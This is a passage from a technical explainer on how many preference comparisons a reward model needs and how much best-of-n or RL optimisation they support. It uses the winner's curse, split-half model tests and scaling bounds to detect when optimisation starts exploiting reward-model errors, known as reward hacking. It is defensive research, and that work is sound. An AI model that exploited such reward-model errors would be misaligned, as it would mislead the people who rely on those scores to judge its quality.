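Preference models trained on enough such data will come to agree in all three cases. For the evenly split pair, every run will give A and B about the same score and correctly predict a 50% split. Equal scores are reasonable if people waver or see a tie, but if there are two camps, the models agree on an opinion that nobody holds. When the split is 60 to 40, every run will favour the majority's choice, and the other 40% of people will always get the response they like less. The remedy is to learn different preferences for different users, which neither more comparisons nor a larger ensemble can do.

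With few comparisons, it also matters who made them. If the same five people label both halves of a dataset, two models trained on separate halves can agree because both have learned those people's habits. A developer can test for this by splitting the data by annotator, so that each model learns from different people. If agreement is much lower than with a random split of the same size, the models depend on who did the labelling.

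Saravanan and colleagues tested their theory only on synthetic data they built to match their proofs, so it is unclear how common each explanation is in real preference data. They also assume that a person's second answer is independent of the first, given that person's stable views, but real people may remember their first answer. A high τ also doesn't show whether people hold different values or read the instructions differently.

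Their guarantee for classifying individual pairs needs more data than a small project could collect. It requires about 15,000 repeated judgements of a single pair to tell the cases apart with 95% confidence when τ and α each lie 0.1 from the chosen thresholds. Their simulations needed far fewer, and the formula for τ also holds for averages over many pairs. A project could have two people compare 300 pairs and have one of them repeat the comparisons a week later. This would estimate the average gap between the two disagreement rates with a standard error of roughly 4 percentage points, enough to detect a large persistent split but not to identify the pairs responsible.

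## How much optimisation a small dataset can support

When two preference models agree less as optimisation proceeds, the system being optimised has usually begun to exploit the errors of one of them. A loss of agreement is therefore a useful warning, although agreement doesn't show that either model is right. A project with 1,000 comparisons needs a way to predict how soon this exploitation will begin.

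### Why selection drives two models apart

A response can get a high score because it is good or because the model overrates it. Best-of-n selection can't tell these cases apart, so the winner tends to be both better than average and overrated. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate its size for AI systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scores best on a small test. Suppose that true quality varies between candidates with a standard deviation of s, and that each score contains an independent error with a standard deviation of e. If both are normally distributed, the score of the best of n candidates exceeds its true quality by an average of

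κₙ e² / √(s² + e²),

where κₙ is the average highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution (1.03 for n = 4 and 1.77 for n = 16). The effect can be large. In a preregistered experiment with 16 test questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those questions than on fresh ones. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points.

The formula also applies to preference models. If the errors of models A and B are independent, selecting responses with A does not bias B's scores for them upward. B's average score for those responses then equals their average true quality, and the average gap between A's and B's scores is the winner's curse.

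In the invented example below, s is 1 and e is 0.5 for both models, so they order about 80% of ordinary pairs the same way. In the last two columns, one response in 100 is bad, with a true quality of −2. Model A gives these bad responses a score of 4, while model B scores them correctly.

| n | A's score for its choice | B's score for A's choice | A's score, with the flaw | B's score, with the flaw |
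|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 64 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| 256 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 3.9 | −1.7 |

Without the flaw, B's score keeps rising, though it falls further behind A's, so stronger selection always helps. With the flaw, A's score still rises at every step, but B's peaks near n = 16 and then drops far below its starting point. Only about 2% of ordinary pairs contain an overrated response, so a test on ordinary pairs would barely detect them, whereas a sample of 256 responses contains at least one 92% of the time.

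### The two-model test

Bai and colleagues used a split-half test to look for this divergence in reinforcement learning. They adjusted each model's scores by subtracting its average score on several thousand held-out examples. The two models' adjusted scores separated after about 150,000 training samples, which are responses the system generated during training, not human comparisons.

The test used systems and preference models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one series, every system trained against a 52-billion-parameter preference model, while in the other, each trained against a preference model of its own size. The scores eventually diverged in every case. Systems trained against the smaller preference models also ended with poor scores from the 52-billion-parameter checking model, which is the main evidence that larger preference models withstand more optimisation.

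Part of that difference may come from the data. Models with 52 billion parameters had written almost all the responses in the comparisons, so a small system's replies were unlike those the preference models were trained on. Bai and colleagues also point out that larger checking models separated good systems from bad ones more sharply. This is weaker evidence, because a more confident model gives larger score differences anyway, and they had adjusted only the level of the scores, not their spread.

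They describe the test as inconclusive because both preference models might fail in the same way. They therefore asked crowdworkers to compare versions of a later system saved at different points in training. The crowdworkers' judgments showed much less improvement than the preference model had predicted. Much of this gap arose because the crowdworkers' conversations differed from the prompts used to calculate the prediction. A human check is easiest to interpret if people and the preference model judge the same responses.

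### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

Bai and colleagues ran their test at only one dataset size. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data, but found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. They prove that

Δ ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

with natural logarithms and the following symbols:

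- Δ is the average gain in true reward over the original system.
- σ is the standard deviation of true reward among possible responses.
- K is the limit on the KL divergence from the original system.
- M is the number of comparisons.
- p is the probability that any given response is a possible answer to a new prompt.

The proof treats optimisation and data separately. The original system chooses responses without knowing their rewards, so the reward of its choice follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Raising the mean of this distribution by Δ requires a KL divergence of at least Δ²/(2σ²), so a KL divergence of K can raise it by at most σ√(2K).

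M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. In the simplified model, the rewards of different responses are independent, so the comparisons give no information about any other response. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are possible answers to a new prompt. No method can do better than picking the best of these, and the best of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. A slightly more careful argument, which allows for prompts with no suitable response, replaces log N with log(1 + 2pM).

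For best-of-256 selection, K is 4.55. If p = 0.01, then with 600 comparisons log(1 + 2pM) is log 13, or 2.56. This is less than K, so the amount of data limits the gain to at most 2.26σ. With 300,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is 8.70, which is more than K, so the amount of optimisation limits the gain to at most 3.02σ. The next table gives the ceiling for other values of p, still with best-of-256 selection.

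| Comparisons | p = 0.001 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1.26σ | 2.26σ | 3.02σ |
| 1,000 | 1.48σ | 2.47σ | 3.02σ |
| 10,000 | 2.47σ | 3.02σ | 3.02σ |
| 300,000 | 3.02σ | 3.02σ | 3.02σ |

Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in step with log(pM). A smaller K wastes some of the information in the comparisons, while a larger K risks exploiting errors without raising the ceiling. For best-of-n, K is roughly log n − 1, so the recommended n grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. At p = 0.01, the recommended n is about 34 for 600 comparisons and 56 for 1,000.

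These figures shouldn't be used to set n, because p is unknown for a real project. Aouad and colleagues call p a stylised measure of how well comparisons generalise from one prompt to another. At p = 0.1, best-of-256 would be within the limit even with 600 comparisons, but at p = 0.001 the limit would be about n = 7 with 1,000 comparisons. Preference models are also meant to score responses they have never seen, which the simplified model allows only if "response" is read loosely as a type of response. On that reading, a preference model whose features apply equally well to every prompt would behave as if p were large.

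The formula is also only an upper bound. The researchers prove that a suitable method can get within a constant factor of it, but only if p√(2M) is at least 4, which requires 80,000 comparisons at p = 0.01. Their construction also has people compare every pair within one small set of responses, so 1,000 comparisons would cover only 44 responses, far fewer than projects normally cover with that many comparisons.

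### How well the law fits

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They took 1,000 prompts from users of Chatbot Arena, generated 600 responses to each, and had the gold model label 300 pairs per prompt. They fine-tuned models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. For each learned model, they tried values of n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score.

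If data were the limiting factor, this peak should rise linearly with √log M. For best-of-n selection, the table shows R², the share of variation in the peaks that each curve explains. In the noisy condition, the researchers drew each label at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which reversed about a third of the labels.

| Learned model | Labels | √log M | log M | √M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
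| 0.6 billion | Clean | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 |

With clean labels, √log M also fitted the two larger models well, with an R² of 0.989 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.972 for the 4-billion-parameter one. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to √M, but they don't firmly distinguish √log M from log M. The two are hard to tell apart because, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a straight line in log M differs from √log M by at most about 4% of the total rise. For the smallest model, the difference in fit was not significant with either kind of label, and log M fitted slightly better with noisy labels. For the larger models with clean labels, √log M fitted significantly better.

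The two curves mean much the same thing for a developer. Under the √log M law, going from 600 to 1,200 comparisons produces 13% of the total rise between 600 and 300,000, and going from 150,000 to 300,000 produces 10%. Half of the rise is complete by 10,000 comparisons.

The lower end of the curve matters most for small projects, but it is also the least informative. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. A project with 1,000 comparisons would usually have hundreds of prompts, and its model would probably generalise better. Training also used batches of 600 comparisons and a single pass through the data, so the model trained on the smallest dataset received only one weight update. Its low peak may be due as much to too little training as to too little data.

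The experiment used no human labels, and the researchers list a test with human preferences as future work. They also found the best n by looking at the gold scores, which a real project can't do. Their fits describe the height of the peak but not the n at which it occurred, so the advice to increase K with log(pM) remains a prediction.

### A procedure for 1,000 comparisons

Since the formula can't supply a safe n, a team has to estimate one from its own data. A version of the two-model test can do this:

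1. Reserve enough money for about 200 further human judgements that will play no part in training.
2. Split the 1,000 comparisons at random into halves of 500, keeping all comparisons for the same prompt together. Train a model on each half with a different seed, but otherwise with the settings planned for the final model.
3. Generate 256 responses to each of 100 new prompts and score them all with both models.
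4. Measure how often the models order random pairs the same way and how often they make the same best-of-n choice. For each n, also record the second model's average score for the first model's choices.
5. Swap the models' roles, repeat everything with nine other random splits, and average the results.
6. Find the n at which the second model's average score stops rising, and don't optimise beyond it.
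7. Train the final model on all 1,000 comparisons, select responses with that n, and have people compare them with ordinary responses to the same prompts.

Researchers have partly tested steps 2 to 4. Go and colleagues compared pairs of models under best-of-n selection with as few as 100 comparisons each, and Bai and colleagues did the equivalent in reinforcement learning with far more data. Measuring accuracy alone would take less work, but *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of systems optimised against it.

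Step 5 uses cross-fitting, a standard statistical technique. *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains that choosing a winner on one half of the data and valuing it on the other removes the winner's curse but wastes data, and that swapping the halves and averaging the results recovers some of the loss. That the technique suits small preference datasets is an inference. The ten splits share the same 1,000 comparisons, so they provide less evidence than ten pairs of models trained on fresh data would.

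In step 4, the team can reuse the same N responses to a prompt for every n. It can sort them from lowest to highest by the first model's score. The chance that response i is the best of n drawn at random is C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four responses and n = 2, the chances are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Averaging the second model's scores with these weights gives one point on the curve. Aouad and colleagues used an estimator of this kind to reduce noise in their results.

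### Where to stop

The stopping rule in step 6 is also an inference. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the exact condition for the peak when the true reward is known. Let u be a response's percentile under the preference model and r(u) the average true reward at that percentile. At the peak,

∫ r(u) (1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1.

The factor 1 + n log u is positive only for u above e^(−1/n), which is the top 6% of responses at n = 16. Raising n therefore helps only while this top slice is better, on a weighted average, than the responses below it. A team can use the second model's score in place of r(u), but the slice shrinks as n grows, and at n = 128 it contains only two of the 256 responses to each prompt. The score will be noisy at large n, so it makes sense to choose the smallest n whose score is within one standard error of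 the highest.

A gentler alternative to a strict limit on n is to choose randomly among the top candidates, giving those with higher scores a better chance. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots and found a modest benefit, but no single setting worked best throughout.

The chosen n doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, which needs far more KL divergence to get a similar result. A team using reinforcement learning should track the second model's score during training, as Bai and colleagues did, and keep the checkpoint where that score levels off.

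Two models trained on 500 comparisons each usually agree less than two trained on 1,000 would. If doubling the data halves the variance of the random error, a correlation of r between models trained on half the data becomes 2r/(1 + r) between models trained on all of it, so 0.80 becomes 0.89. This correction is reasonable for a CPM. It overestimates agreement between fine-tuned models if part of their disagreement comes from random seeds, since more data may not reduce that part. More data can even lower agreement when both models trained on half the data rely on a crude shortcut such as length and would agree less after learning something subtler.

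The same caution applies to the stopping point. In a different setting, *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) shows that an estimate from split data applies to the rule fitted to the smaller sample, not to the rule fitted to all the data. A preference model trained on the full dataset can probably withstand somewhat more optimisation than models trained on half of it, so a stopping point estimated from the halves tends to be too early.

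Shared error has the opposite effect. If both models overrate confident mistakes, the second model's score keeps rising after true quality has begun to fall. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) describes a simulation of placing refugees in cities, designed so that no policy could beat random placement. Evaluation with a learned model still reported employment gains of about 60%. The paper also gives examples in which the reported gain is spurious even though a second model, trained on separate data, evaluates the first model's choices. One cause is regularisation, which pulls estimates towards cautious values where data is thin and so distorts both models in the same direction. Preference models trained by the same recipe on two halves of one dataset can have the same problem.

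### What the reserved judgements can detect

Only the human judgements in step 7 can reveal errors that the models share. With 200 judgements, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 3.5 percentage points. If the models predict that people will prefer the selected response 70% of the time and people prefer it only 55% of the time, the gap is too large to be chance. The models may still be overconfident in general. Testing each half-size model on the 500 comparisons it was not trained on can check for this. If its predictions are accurate on those comparisons but not on selected responses, optimisation is the more likely cause.

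Results from far fewer than 200 reserved judgements would be hard to interpret. Hu and Tang found that keeping 64 questions out of selection removed the average bias in reported gains, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Even 200 judgements are too few to identify the best n precisely, because people might prefer best-of-16 to best-of-8 responses only 52% of the time. If the team uses the reserved judgements to choose between several values of n, it also needs new ones for an unbiased final test.

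When the check fails, new comparisons should use outputs from the optimised system, because that is where the preference model's errors now matter. In simulations with a gold model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimisation shrank as the reward model was retrained over successive rounds, although the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original system was the most robust option, though less flexible. A team with money for another 300 comparisons could therefore collect them in two or three rounds, repeating the split-half test before each.
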